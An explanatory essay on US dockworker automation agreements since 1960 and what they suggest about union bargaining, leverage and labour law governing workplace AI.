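# Dockworker automation agreements as a model for union limits on workplace AI

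## What the dock agreements were and why they are compared with AI clauses

Dockworker automation agreements are union contracts that set the terms on which port employers may bring in machines that do dockworkers' jobs. In the United States, two unions have negotiated them since 1960: the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) on the Pacific coast, and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. At first, the unions mostly accepted the machines in exchange for money or guaranteed pay for their members. Later contracts added bans on some equipment, a procedure that employers must complete before they buy new technology, and fines that accumulate daily. The current ILA contract explicitly bars artificial intelligence from clerical work.

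Unions in other industries now bargain over AI, and their position resembles the dockworkers'. Management wants the technology and will control it, and members may end up with less work, or with software deciding how they do it. These unions could borrow wording from more than sixty years of dock contracts, but whether it would help them depends on why it worked on the docks.

### From loose cargo to the container

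In the 1950s most international cargo travelled loose. Marc Levinson, a historian of container shipping, describes dockworkers loading ships with individual barrels of chemicals, bales of cotton and crates of machinery. The U.S. Supreme Court described the process in a 1980 ruling on containers. Trucks brought the cargo to the head of the pier, where longshoremen, the American term for dockworkers, took it off the tailgate piece by piece, checked it, sorted it and put it on pallets. They moved the pallets to the ship's side by forklift and lifted them into the hold with a sling or hook. Incoming cargo went through the same steps in reverse.

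Machines were reducing longshore work well before containers arrived. The Oakland Museum of California reports in *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* that five gangs needed seven ten-hour shifts to unload a ship of raw sugar in sacks, or 6,650 man-hours (which implies 19 men to a gang). From 1942, some raw sugar came in bulk and was unloaded by conveyor belt, which took 1,000 man-hours. For containers, the museum reports that longshore work on a ship fell by 92 per cent, from 11,088 hours to about 850. It doesn't identify the ship or give the tonnage, so the container figures show only the rough scale of the change.

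A container is a reusable metal box that a crane can move between ship and shore unopened and that fits onto a truck chassis. At the time of the ruling, containers were 20 to 40 feet long and could carry more than 30,000 pounds. They saved shipping lines money on handling, packaging and pilferage, but according to the U.S. Supreme Court, the largest gain was probably time, because container ships spend far less of it idle in port. Longshoremen lost work because each ton needed fewer workers on the pier, and because the remaining packing and unpacking (called "stuffing" and "stripping" in the trade) could now be done miles inland, in warehouses, by workers outside their union.

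### Two unions and two settlements in 1960

The ILWU began as the ILA's Pacific Coast District, which broke away in 1937, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Pacific coast *Wage Chronology* (1977). The next year the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union representation, ruled that the Pacific coast was a single bargaining unit, except for a few workers around Puget Sound who joined the ILWU later. In 1949 two employer associations merged to form the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), which still bargains for the employers. According to the PMA's *Contract Highlights*, one contract now governs 29 ports, where 16,055 registered ILWU members worked in 2024.

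The Atlantic side took far longer to unite. For decades the ILA settled with the New York Shipping Association, which represented employers in that port only, and other North Atlantic ports copied much of the result. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' North Atlantic *Wage Chronology* (1972), about 60,000 longshoremen struck in 1956 for a single contract from Maine to Texas, and a federal court temporarily barred the union from bargaining for one. The employers' present organisation, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), says in *Our History* that the 1996 negotiations produced the first contract to bind every Atlantic and Gulf port. The employers incorporated USMX in 1997.

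So there was no mechanisation agreement between the ILA and USMX in 1960; USMX was 37 years from existing. The mistake is an easy one to make, because the current contract between them reprints a 1960 document in an appendix and still dates its first container royalty, a charge per ton on containers that workers outside the ILA pack or unpack, to that year. Two separate settlements date from that autumn, on opposite coasts:

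- On October 18, 1960, the ILWU and the PMA signed the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). Employers gained the freedom to change working methods and paid into a fund for the workers in return. It covered the whole coast and ran to July 1966.
- On November 16, 1960, a three-member arbitration board in New York fixed the container royalty. Its award bound the ILA and the New York Shipping Association, and nobody else.

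The dates given above come from the documents themselves, but later accounts give different ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics dates the New York award to November 22, and the Oakland Museum of California dates the Pacific agreement to January 1961, perhaps because it took effect only once both sides had ratified it.

The more important difference is that the Pacific coast union negotiated a price for giving up work rules that employers wanted removed, while New York employers already had the right to use containers under their 1959 contract, and the board decided what they would pay for it. The U.S. Supreme Court identified that contract as the first with a container clause. Elsewhere on the East Coast, employers in Boston and Baltimore accepted the principle of a container fund but could not agree on the details with the ILA, and the agreements in Philadelphia and Hampton Roads had no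 fund.

### Chronology, 1960 to 2026

- **October 1960.** The ILWU and the PMA sign the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement.
- **November 1960.** The New York arbitration board sets the first container royalty.
- **1965.** New York dockworkers accept a contract that combines smaller gangs with a guaranteed work year, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics records.
- **1969.** The ILA and the New York Shipping Association adopt the Rules on Containers, which reserve some packing and unpacking for ILA members.
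- **1972.** After a long strike, the ILWU and the PMA agree on a weekly pay guarantee.
- **1977.** Ocean carriers and the ILA agree on a Job Security Program for 36 ports from Maine to Texas, by USMX's account.
- **1985.** The Supreme Court upholds the Rules on Containers as lawful work preservation, a doctrine that lets unions bargain to keep their members' traditional work. The U.S. Department of Justice (1988) cites this ruling together with the one from 1980, which had sent the question back to the labour board.
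- **1996.** ILA employers on both the Atlantic and Gulf coasts come under one contract for the first time.
- **2002 and 2008.** PMA members win the right to introduce new technology, and then automation, at Pacific terminals, according to the Pacific Maritime Association.
- **2019.** The Pacific Maritime Association (2019) writes in an appeal over Pier 400, a Los Angeles terminal, that its contracts with the ILWU allow for automation.
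- **2024 to 2025.** ILA members strike in October 2024; FreightWaves, in *Chief negotiator on union longshore pact to lead USMX*, shows them at Port Houston. The Federal Maritime Commission's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement* record dates the new settlement to March 11, 2025.
- **2026.** USMX issues the full text of the contract, which runs to September 2030.

### How a US union contract works

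The newest of these documents, USMX's *Master Contract* (2026), can serve as the example, since it contains all the usual parts.

A contract covers a bargaining unit, the group of workers the union represents. The ILA's unit consists of longshoremen, clerks, checkers and maintenance employees on ships and terminals in every port from Maine to Texas. The ILA is their exclusive representative, so an employer cannot make separate deals with individual workers. Supervisors are outside the unit, and the contract forbids them to do the work it reserves for ILA members. Lawyers and unions call this reserved work the union's jurisdiction.

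This contract lasts six years. Promises about technology usually expire with the contract, and then the parties bargain again. The union can lose those promises in the next round or have to concede more to keep them.

Under a no-strike clause, the ILA agrees not to stop work during the contract term, giving up its strongest source of leverage, and the employers agree not to lock workers out, apart from listed exceptions. In December 1954, ILA members in New York voted down a tentative agreement, mainly because of its no-strike and arbitration clauses, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A few weeks later they accepted a softened version by almost three to one, with a guarantee that existing port practices would stay as they were.

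In exchange for labour peace, the union gets a grievance procedure. Suppose a terminal works a ship with no checker in the gang, although the contract requires one. The union files a grievance, and a local committee with three members from each side must hear it within 30 days. If the committee misses that deadline without an agreed extension, the side that filed the grievance wins. Otherwise the committee has ten days to decide, and the loser can appeal a split decision to an industry committee with sixteen members from each side. If that committee deadlocks, the case goes to grievance arbitration, where a neutral arbitrator from a standing panel makes a binding ruling on whether anyone broke the contract. If an employer defies a final committee decision, one of the listed exceptions allows the ILA to refuse to work for that employer until it complies. Disputes over jurisdiction and new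 technology have their own procedures and committees.

Arbitrators can also write a missing term instead of enforcing an existing one. The New York board of 1960 did this when it set the royalty. The two sides had failed to agree on a figure, and nobody had accused the shipping companies of a breach.

While a grievance is pending, work normally continues as the employer directs. The 1960 Pacific agreement made this explicit, with an exception for genuine health and safety disputes. If a union objects to a machine, its members may therefore work beside it for months before the dispute is decided, unless the contract bars its use until then, as the current ILA contract does.

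### AI that does the work, and AI that manages the worker

Discussions of "AI clauses" tend to merge technology that does a worker's task with software used to make decisions about the worker. At a terminal gate, for example, a camera system that reads container numbers does the task of the clerk who records them. Other software leaves that task with the clerk but scores the clerk's speed, uses the score to assign the next week's shifts, or flags the clerk for discipline. This second kind is usually called algorithmic management, a term that includes systems that only advise a human manager.

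Automation and algorithmic management harm workers in different ways and need different remedies. When software takes over a task, a union can count the lost hours and jobs, then ask for a minimum crew, a payment for each ton, or a promise to shrink the workforce only as people leave. Algorithmic management can harm workers without eliminating any jobs. A royalty on containers does not help a worker whom a scoring system has unfairly suspended, and a guaranteed minimum crew does not slow the pace that the software sets.

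Dock clauses deal mostly with machines that do dockworkers' jobs. Employers who signed the USMX contract "shall not use automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" for clerical functions, which include checking cargo at the hatch, planning the stow, recording what comes in and goes out, and timekeeping. The clause protects the timekeeper's job, but it does not restrict what a manager may do with longshoremen's hours once a clerk has recorded them.

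Two dock arrangements, however, limit how management treats people already at work. The 1960 Pacific agreement prohibited "speed up", which it defined as an onerous workload on the individual worker. The ILWU and the PMA have also shared supervision of the dispatch halls that send workers to jobs, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics noted in 1977. These arrangements are closer precedents for a clause on scheduling or monitoring software than any provision on cranes.

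### What makes a clause enforceable

For either kind of AI, a clause is enforceable if the parties can define a breach, someone on the union's side can notice it, the union can prove it to a neutral person, and the employer then pays more than it gained. All four are necessary, because a heavy fine won't deter an employer if breaches go unnoticed, and complete records are little help if the contract doesn't define a breach.

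An early promise shows how a clause can fail. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that in 1958, during a dispute over containers, the New York Shipping Association assured the port's arbitrator that using them would eliminate no jobs during the contract. The union could easily notice lost jobs, but it would have had trouble proving that containers were the cause, because an employer could always blame slack trade and nobody could know how many jobs there would have been without containers.

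The present ban on AI in clerical work is much easier to enforce, at least on paper. USMX and the ILA defined the protected functions one by one. Selected ILA clerks get read-only access to the terminal's operating software, including the record of who changed what, so they may be able to spot work that no clerk did. The local union can then ask for an audit by an outside auditor whom both sides choose. If the auditor finds that a terminal has used technology in violation of the contract's technology article, the terminal owes $10,000 a day, and the ILA may withhold labour if the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation.

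Access to records is the part with the least precedent in the container era. A longshoreman could see a container go past on a truck, but a software change may be invisible from the pier, and a union without access to the system might learn of it only when the work stopped coming.

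## Assessing whether the union can stop the work

An employer accepts outside audits and a $10,000 daily penalty only when refusing would cost it more. On the docks, refusing can lead to a strike, which is expensive because the employer has few other ways to get the work done. The number of strikers matters much less, as a 2026 dispute over 250 security guards showed.

### Why a small workforce can close a port

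A terminal operator can't move its work elsewhere during a strike, as a manufacturer with another plant may be able to, because its berths, cranes and rail connections are in one place. But ships can move, so if dockworkers struck a single port, carriers would call at the next one. A strike from Maine to Texas removes that option, which helps explain why ILA members struck in 1956 for a single contract. Carriers can still send some cargo through the Pacific coast, but the detour takes longer and costs more, and it works only if the ILWU's members agree to handle the extra ships.

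Containers eliminated most longshore hours, but they also gave each remaining worker more leverage. Each striker now holds up far more cargo than a longshoreman with a hook did in 1955, and delay is more expensive because a strike cancels the time containers save in port.

A union's ability to stop work after an employer adopts AI depends on who runs the system. Dockworkers kept that ability because container cranes needed operators, and the operators belonged to the union. If the people who keep an AI system running work for the software vendor, the system would keep operating even if every union member walked out.

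### One contract for a coast

The ILA's contract for container work binds the shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations that belong to USMX. It also binds the stevedores, which are the companies that carriers hire to load and unload ships. Other companies can subscribe to it. Local agreements may add to its terms but cannot contradict them.

Article XVIII of USMX's contract lets the ILA refuse work for companies that don't subscribe to it. The ILA may refuse to load or unload a non-subscribing carrier's ships, or to do "any work ancillary thereto". If an employer of dockworkers doesn't subscribe, the ILA may refuse all work for it at the facilities it operates. A shipping line that declined to sign in order to avoid the technology rules would therefore have to find other labour at each port where it calls, or stop calling there. It also couldn't count on subscribing later,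 because a company outside USMX needs the consent of both USMX and the ILA.

The value of the right to refuse depends on how much the company needs the ILA's labour. A carrier that could use a terminal staffed by other workers could ignore a refusal, but few carriers have that option because the union represents the workers at nearly every container terminal on the coast.

This arrangement also protects employers. Competing terminals pay the same wage scale and accept the same limits on machines, so none loses business to a rival by agreeing to them. AI clauses usually lack this protection. A call-centre company that promises a union to keep people on the phones must still bid for work against companies that have made no such promise, and its managers can truthfully tell the union so.

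The contract also recognises the right of employees "not to cross a bona fide picket line". ILA members gave up most of their own right to strike until 2030, but they may refuse to work when another union pickets a terminal. Crews, clerks, mechanics and guards often belong to different unions or to different branches of one union, and each group is stronger if the others will stop work to support it.

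### Three days in October 2024

The ILA used this leverage when its previous contract expired on September 30, 2024. About 45,000 dockworkers walked out early the next morning, the first full stoppage on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts since 1977. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the strike came at the peak of the holiday shipping season and affected 36 ports, which handled about half the cargo entering and leaving the United States by ship.

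NPR's *Ports' strike ends, as dockworkers reach agreement on wages* (Hsu, 2024) reported that the union's two main demands were a raise of $5 an hour in each of six years, or 77 per cent in all, and a ban on all automation at the ports. By the evening of October 3 the employers had raised their wage offer from about 50 per cent to 62 per cent, and the union suspended the strike. The two sides extended the old contract to January 15, 2025, and left automation for further talks.

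The wage settlement came closer to the demand than those percentages suggest, because the largest raises come first. The table compares the contract's top hourly rates with those that six $5 raises would have produced, starting from $39.

| Year beginning October 1 | Union demand | Final contract |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $44 | $45 |
| 2025 | $49 | $50 |
| 2026 | $54 | $54 |
| 2027 | $59 | $57 |
| 2028 | $64 | $60 |
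| 2029 | $69 | $63 |

Over the six years, a worker at the top rate who works the same hours every year will earn about 97 per cent of what they would have earned under the union's demand. The union's main concession is the final rate, which is $6 below its demand and will be the starting point for the next negotiation.

The employers made this offer before the strike had done much damage. Most retailers had stocked up or shipped early, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and economists expected serious harm only if a strike lasted much more than a week. The employers presumably wanted to avoid a long strike. Dock strikes can last for months, as the Pacific coast strike of 1971–72 did.

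Government can also cut a strike short. After employers locked out West Coast dockworkers in 2002, President George W. Bush obtained a court order that reopened the ports. President Joe Biden did not seek one during the 2024 strike. When it ended, he called the wage agreement "critical progress towards a strong contract", CBS News reported.

The dispute over automation took three more months to settle. FreightWaves' *Union, employers resume war of words in East Coast port contract dispute* reports that the ILA broke off talks on November 13 and accused the employers of trying to force automation language into the new contract. In December President-elect Donald Trump met the union's president, Harold Daggett, and then wrote that the savings from automation were "nowhere near the distress, hurt and harm" it caused American workers. Trump had now publicly sided with the union, and the employers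 faced a second strike deadline five days before his inauguration.

The two sides resumed talks on January 7 and announced a deal the next day. According to an unnamed source familiar with the talks, cited by Wiseman (2025) in *U.S. longshoremen have reached a tentative agreement with ports and shippers*, the deal would give ports more leeway to introduce modernising technology, require them to hire new workers when they did so, and rule out full automation. Members of both organisations later ratified the contract.

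The same strike threat won nearly all of the money but only part of the automation demand. One likely reason is that employers valued the two differently. A raise costs a known amount for six years, and every competitor on the coast pays it too. A ban on all automation would have held terminals to existing methods. Port operators complain that Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore are already ahead, and the ban would have let them widen that lead. Wiseman also points out that the union could still shrink under its compromise, because more efficient terminals may need fewer workers in future even if ports protect every existing job.

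### The watchmen's dispute of 2026

Local 26, a branch of the ILWU, represents about 250 unarmed watchmen at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. They check identification at terminal gates, patrol, and report safety concerns. Their contract expired in July 2025, and they worked under extensions while their union negotiated with the PMA. The main Pacific coast dock contract, which runs to 2028, does not cover them.

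On October 23, 2026, the local's president, Luisa Gratz, wrote to warn other maritime unions of a possible strike and ask for their support. *Strike Threat Looms at Eight Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Terminals* (Schuler, 2026) lists the eight locations; later reports mention six container terminals. The union representing ships' deck officers promised its members guidance as the deadline approached. By then, the watchmen had authorised a strike that could have begun on November 1.

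The watchmen make up about 2 per cent of the ILWU's workforce at the two ports. *Strike Threat Looms at Ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach* (Schuler, 2026) reports PMA figures showing that the six terminals handle about 85 per cent of Long Beach's cargo and 33 per cent of Los Angeles's. Together that is more than half the cargo at the two ports. According to *Strike vote by security workers threatens to halt most cargo* (Donegan, 2026), the two ports handle over 31 per cent of the nation's containerised cargo. On these figures, 250 guards could have held up more than 15 per cent of all containerised cargo in the United States.

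The guards could not have stopped the work alone. Many people can check credentials, so if everyone else had kept working, the terminals could probably have found substitutes within days. The threat came from the thousands of longshore workers, clerks and foremen who might refuse to cross the guards' picket line. Reports differ on how certain that was. Donegan writes that they "could" honour it, while The Maritime Executive's *LA/Long Beach Terminals Reach Deal With Union Watchmen to Avoid Strike* (2026) says that all the union's longshoremen were expected to. The strike never happened, but the employers acted as though the workers would honour the picket line.

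On November 20 more than 110 trade associations, including the National Retail Federation and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, urged both sides to settle. They warned that clearing a backlog of containers could take weeks or months after work resumed (Schuler, 2026, *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal*). The PMA publicised an estimate that cargo through the six terminals was associated with $885 billion of economic activity in 2025. The estimate covers everything connected with a year's cargo, so a strike of a few weeks would have cost far less.

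The employers' last published offer included a $3,200 bonus for each watchman and raises that would take average full-time earnings from more than $170,000 a year to $198,000. It kept health care free for the workers and increased the largest pensions to $93,200 a year. These figures come from the PMA, and the union did not comment on them. Even allowing for some exaggeration, unarmed guards in most American workplaces earn far less, and the difference gives some idea of how much watchmen gain from having a picket line that other workers respect.

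The two sides reached a tentative agreement on November 21, with help from federal mediators. gCaptain's *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026) reports that Local 26's members still had to ratify the agreement and that the old contract would stay in force until they did. No vote result had surfaced by early December.

The dispute is evidence only of how much work a small group can threaten to stop. Cameras and software can check a credential at a gate, and technology may have come up in the talks, but nothing published indicates that this was a fight over automation. The PMA's account of its offer covers pay, health care and pensions, and the terms of the agreement were not yet available when *Security Workers Reach Deal, Averting Strike at LA, Long Beach Ports* (2026) appeared.

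### Call centres, newsrooms, hospitals and warehouses

A union considering an AI clause can ask the same questions about its workplace that a port employer asks before a strike, which are whether the work can move elsewhere and whether the people who stay can do it. It also has to ask whether the disputed technology could do the work during the strike. This rarely worried longshoremen, because a terminal needs years to install automated cranes, but a company that already uses AI for part of a job may be able to extend it to the rest in an afternoon.

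A company can work around a strike much more easily at a call centre than at a port. It can route calls to another site or country within minutes, and supervisors can take the urgent ones. If an AI system already answers routine calls, the company can let it answer more and accept some angry customers for a while. A strike has the best chance of working if it disrupts calls that the system handles badly and the company must answer, such as fraud reports at a bank. Even then, the union needs to represent workers at the other sites that would receive those calls.

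During a newsroom strike, editors outside the union can still fill the site with agency copy, stories held in reserve, and text that AI has summarised, rewritten or translated. The site will lack original reporting, which requires someone to persuade a source to talk or sit through a trial. Readers and advertisers may take weeks to notice, whereas a shipping line notices a dock strike on the first morning. Journalists therefore have the most leverage just before events that can't wait, such as an election, and at publications that sell exclusive news rather than volume.

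Hospitals are more like ports. Patients in intensive care can't go to another state at short notice, the law limits who may treat them, and a chatbot can't turn a patient or insert an IV line. But hospitals hire temporary nurses, and US law requires a union to give ten days' notice of a hospital strike, which leaves time to book them and postpone planned operations. AI could help hospitals during a strike without replacing anyone at the bedside, because software that drafts notes, tracks vital signs or builds rosters would let a smaller staff who know the hospital less well get through a shift.

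Experienced workers are hard to replace partly because of what they know. Algorithmic management software that gives step-by-step instructions and schedules people automatically reduces what a newcomer needs to know. A union that objects to such software only because it speeds up the work may overlook that it also makes a strike easier for the employer to withstand.

A warehouse falls somewhere in between. Someone has to pick and load the goods in the building, so a company with a single warehouse is nearly as exposed as a terminal. A large retailer, however, can fill the same orders from other warehouses, perhaps by changing little more than a setting in its ordering software. Robots that carry shelves keep running during a strike, but the company still needs people to pick, pack and load until robots can do those tasks reliably. Truck drivers who refuse to cross the picket line could help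 a warehouse union a good deal.

In all four workplaces, when the union negotiates matters more than it did on the docks. If the AI improves during a three-year contract, the employer will be better able to do without the union's members by the next negotiation, and the union may be unable to win the same terms again. Dockworkers have had the same worry since 1960, but cranes and conveyor belts spread slowly enough that their union usually entered the next negotiation with most of its leverage.

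Only 9.9 per cent of US employees belonged to a union in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics: 5.9 per cent in the private sector and 32.2 per cent in the public sector. These rates change slowly. Because private-sector membership is so low, a typical private employer that signs an AI clause has mostly non-union competitors, and one facing a strike can typically send work to non-union sites. Public agencies can't move a school or a fire station, but federal law forbids federal employees to strike, and many states forbid strikes by their own public employees.

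### What unions with less leverage have won

Leverage doesn't fully explain what unions win on AI. Some unions have AI clauses even though they can't stop the work, and some that can stop it don't get everything they ask for.

The ILWU can close the Pacific coast's ports much as the ILA can close the Atlantic's, and it also bargains with one employers' group, the PMA, under one contract. Yet PMA members won the right to automate terminals in 2008, while the ILA went on strike for a ban on automation in 2024 and got much of one. The two unions had similar power but used it for different things. Leverage limits what a union can get in total, and its members and leaders decide how much of that to take as pay, pensions or control over machines.

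Unions with little power to stop work have also won agreements on AI. In December 2023 the Communications Workers of America announced one for about 300 video-game testers at ZeniMax, a Microsoft subsidiary. The testers had not gone on strike, and Microsoft could have sent much of their work to contractors. The agreement requires ZeniMax to notify the union when AI may affect its members' work, and to bargain over the effects if the union asks. Microsoft had other reasons to agree. While regulators were reviewing its purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, it had promised the union that it would stay neutral in organising drives, and it was promoting itself as a responsible developer of AI.

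The terms are milder than the dock ban on AI in clerical work, because ZeniMax may still introduce the technology after talking. A promise to give notice barely restricts an employer, so a union may be able to get one through goodwill or by mildly embarrassing the company. Stronger terms have tended to require a stoppage. The Writers Guild of America won limits on AI in screenwriting in 2023 after striking for 148 days against studios that had finished films and old series to sell in the meantime. A handful of contracts can't establish a rule, but these fit the idea that leverage affects how strict a clause is more than whether a union gets one.

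A union also needs less power to enforce a clause than to win it. Once the employer has signed, the union can take a breach to an arbitrator without striking. Journalists at Politico did this successfully over AI in 2025. For a union with little leverage, a modest, precise promise may be more useful than an ambitious one that an arbitrator can't apply.

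## Checking what the law lets a union bargain over

Even a union that can't stop the work has some say over workplace AI. The National Labor Relations Act requires most private employers in the United States to bargain with a union before they change "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Both sides must negotiate in good faith over these matters, known as mandatory subjects, but neither has to agree to anything. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can usually put its last offer into effect.

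Employers and unions may also bargain over other lawful matters, but neither side may hold up a contract or stop work over them. A demand to keep work that members already do generally counts as a mandatory subject of bargaining, so the ILA could strike over automation in 2024.

The distinction still matters after the two sides sign a contract. In spring 2026 the NLRB, the federal labour board, reversed a judge's finding that an employer of Texas musicians had violated labour law by changing contract terms on how the players elected their on-site union committee. The board did so because the election was not a mandatory subject of bargaining. In such cases a union can still claim a breach of contract before an arbitrator or a court, but it cannot get a remedy from the board.

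### Decisions and their effects

When a business change eliminates jobs, an employer may have to bargain over the decision itself or only over its effects on workers. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in two cases.

Fibreboard, a California manufacturer, dismissed its maintenance workers in 1959 and hired a contractor to do the same work in the same plant. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained first. The company had not invested capital or changed its line of business. It wanted to cut labour costs, and a union can respond to that with an offer of its own. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit it. In his view, an employer that invests in labour-saving machinery makes a choice at the "core of entrepreneurial control" and has no duty to bargain over it.

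First National Maintenance cleaned buildings for other businesses. After a dispute over its fee, it gave up its contract at a Brooklyn nursing home and dismissed about 35 workers. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Court held that the company could end the contract without bargaining over that decision, since the union had no influence over the fee. An employer must bargain over a decision of this kind only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. The company still had to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay, early enough for the talks to matter. In a footnote, the Court declined to say how its test would apply to automation, and it has never settled the question.

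### When an employer buys an AI system

Suppose an insurer employs 60 clerks to assess claims and subscribes to an AI system that can do most of their work. The union would compare this with *Fibreboard*, because the insurer still sells the same policies from the same offices, pays a monthly fee instead of building anything, and has replaced its clerks with an outside supplier. The insurer would quote Stewart on labour-saving machinery and add that software is not another company's workforce.

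Much could depend on why the insurer bought the AI system. If the internal business case rests only on saving salaries, the union can offer other savings, and bargaining could change the decision. If the insurer wants to settle claims within a minute at three in the morning, concessions on pay won't achieve that. A union that hopes to challenge the decision should therefore ask early for the documents behind it. Employers must generally hand over information that a union needs for bargaining.

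The insurer has to bargain over the effects in either case, including who leaves first, what severance they get, and whether clerks can retrain or move to other jobs. But the penalty for skipping these talks may be only two weeks' pay per worker, under a remedy the board has used since 1968. The daily fine in the dock contract would quickly exceed that amount.

Unions have a stronger legal position on algorithmic management. In *First National Maintenance*, the Court described production quotas, work rules and the order of layoffs as almost entirely matters between employer and employee. Software that schedules, scores or disciplines people deals with much the same things. The board has treated hidden workplace cameras as a mandatory subject of bargaining since its 1997 *Colgate-Palmolive* decision.

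Marvin Kaplan, a former chairman of the board who now works for a management-side law firm, takes a similar view in Jackson Lewis' *When AI Sets the Bargaining Table* (2026). Kaplan says an employer that tracks how long its delivery trucks stop must bargain over the tracking and over how it uses the data, such as whether a long stop can lead to discipline. His advice carries some weight because a lawyer on the employers' side has little reason to exaggerate their duties.

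The law helps unions more with software that manages their members than with software that replaces them. The dock contracts focus more on replacement, and the unions had to win those job protections through bargaining and strikes because they could not count on the board to require talks.

### How a union can waive its right to bargain

A union can sign away its right to bargain over a change, often without thinking of AI. Most contracts contain a management-rights clause, which lists what the employer may decide alone. A typical one might allow management to "determine the methods, equipment and technology of operation". Kaplan reports that most union contracts still have no language on AI, so employers rely on clauses like this one.

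Whether the clause is enough depends on which of two tests the board applies:

- Under "contract coverage", the board reads the clause in its ordinary sense and asks whether the employer's action falls within it. A new program that scores clerks' typing is arguably "technology of operation", so the employer could install it without bargaining.
- Under "clear and unmistakable waiver", the employer must show that the union knowingly gave up bargaining over this particular kind of change. General words about technology would probably not cover individual scoring, least of all if nobody mentioned it during negotiations.

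The board now applies the stricter test. Foley & Lardner's *National Labor Relations Board Makes It Difficult for Unionized Employers* (2024) traces the change to *Endurance Environmental Solutions*, a dispute over an employer's decision to install cameras. The ruling restored a standard that the board had followed for more than 70 years, according to the NLRB's *Board Returns to ‘Clear and Unmistakable Waiver’ Standard*. It overturned *MV Transportation*, the 2019 decision that had introduced the looser contract coverage test. Kaplan, who was in the 2019 majority, still favours that test but cautions employers against assuming that a general clause is enough while the stricter one applies.

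The present test may not last. By tradition the board needs three votes to overrule a precedent, and the Senate confirmed a third Republican member on August 7, 2026. Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* (2026) expects the board to restore contract coverage when a suitable case arrives, and gives a timetable of 12 to 24 months for such reversals. The board's chief prosecutor, Carey, writes in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026) that *Endurance* should be overturned, though regional offices are to apply existing law in the meantime. The new majority's first reversal, reported in Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*, came in September. It concerned employees' outbursts and did not change the waiver test.

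An employer that loses before the board can get around the board's test by appealing to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, wherever the dispute arose. By 2019 that court had used contract coverage for more than 25 years, and in 2016 it sanctioned the board for continuing to argue for the other test there, according to NLRB's *Board Adopts Contract Coverage Standard*. The court also held in 2005 that a clause allowing an employer to make a decision ordinarily covers that decision's effects too. Kaplan advises employers to expect bargaining over effects even where a clause lets them introduce AI on their own, but a union would be safer with a sentence in the contract that keeps its right to bargain over effects.

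Carey also intends to challenge two 2023 rulings, *Wendt* and *Tecnocap*, which make it harder for an employer to justify a change by pointing to its past practice. The rulings could matter a good deal for software, because a company that has updated its scheduling program every few months for years might present a new AI feature as one more update.

### What the board has said about AI and monitoring

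The board has no general rule on workplace AI. It came closest in October 2022, when its general counsel at the time, Jennifer Abruzzo, argued in a memo that intrusive electronic monitoring and algorithmic management could interfere with employees' right to organise. Venable's *Acting NLRB GC Cowen Rescinds Multiple Abruzzo-Era Memos* (2025) describes a presumption in the memo that such practices broke the law unless the employer could justify them. This was the general counsel's position as prosecutor, and the board never adopted it. William Cowen, the acting general counsel, withdrew the memo on February 14, 2025 (NLRB, *General Counsel Memos*).

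The worry behind it was plausible. Kaplan recalls a meeting during his time on the board at which someone described an AI model that could track employees' interest in a union from their emails. Cowen's withdrawal ended a campaign for a broader rule, but it did not make such a program legal, because spying on organising is unlawful whatever tool an employer uses.

The duty to bargain over monitoring did not depend on the memo. On September 29, 2025, administrative law judge Michael Rosas ruled that InfraSource, a construction company, had broken the law by putting cameras in its vehicles without bargaining. Bloomberg Law's *Company Must Bargain Over Security Cameras, NLRB Judge Says* (2025) reports that the two unions in the case represented workers at seven sites in Washington state and also complained that the company had warned and suspended workers who covered the cameras. The company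 appealed to the board that December. The NLRB's docket, *InfraSource Services, LLC*, still listed the case as open in spring 2026, almost two years after the unions' complaint.

Part of the delay arose because the board had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025, as Fisher Phillips' *What Employers Should Expect from the NLRB in 2026* explains. Carey's August memo lists no precedents on AI or electronic monitoring among those to revisit. For now, unions must argue from older cases about cameras and tests, and a company could replace a monitoring program twice before the board rules on the original.

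### Why hiring tools are hardest to reach

A union usually has no right to bargain over a program that screens job applicants, even though the program may determine who joins the workforce. In the leading case, *Star Tribune* (1989), a Minneapolis newspaper had begun testing applicants for drugs and alcohol without bargaining with its union. The National Labor Relations Board ruled that the newspaper had no duty to bargain over the tests. Applicants were not employees for bargaining purposes, because they did no work for the newspaper, earned nothing from it and might never be hired. The board also found that the tests did not affect existing employees closely enough to be a mandatory subject of bargaining.

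In another case that year, *Johnson-Bateman*, the board ruled that a company did have to bargain over testing employees who had been injured at work. By the same reasoning, an employer must bargain over AI that ranks its own staff for promotion but can use the same program on outside applicants without bargaining. An employer may not reject applicants for supporting a union, but they would have trouble proving that a scoring program did so, since few ever learn their score.

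A union can still ask for a say in hiring, and an employer can agree. USMX's contract requires new dockworkers to pass ability and proficiency tests "approved by Management and the ILA", so a terminal would need the union's consent to replace one of those tests with an AI assessment. Most unions would have to win such a clause without threatening to strike, because they may not strike over a subject that isn't mandatory. A union that runs a hiring hall is in a stronger position, because the board treats hiring halls as a mandatory subject. Most other applicants have to rely on discrimination law or state laws on workplace AI for protection.

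### The Rules on Containers

Besides setting what an employer must discuss, the law prohibits some clauses even when the employer is willing to sign them. Since 1959, Section 8(e) of the Act has barred most agreements in which an employer promises a union that it will stop using another company's products or doing business with that company. Congress wanted to keep unions from drawing outside companies into their disputes. The ILA spent almost two decades defending its main container clause against claims that it violated this ban.

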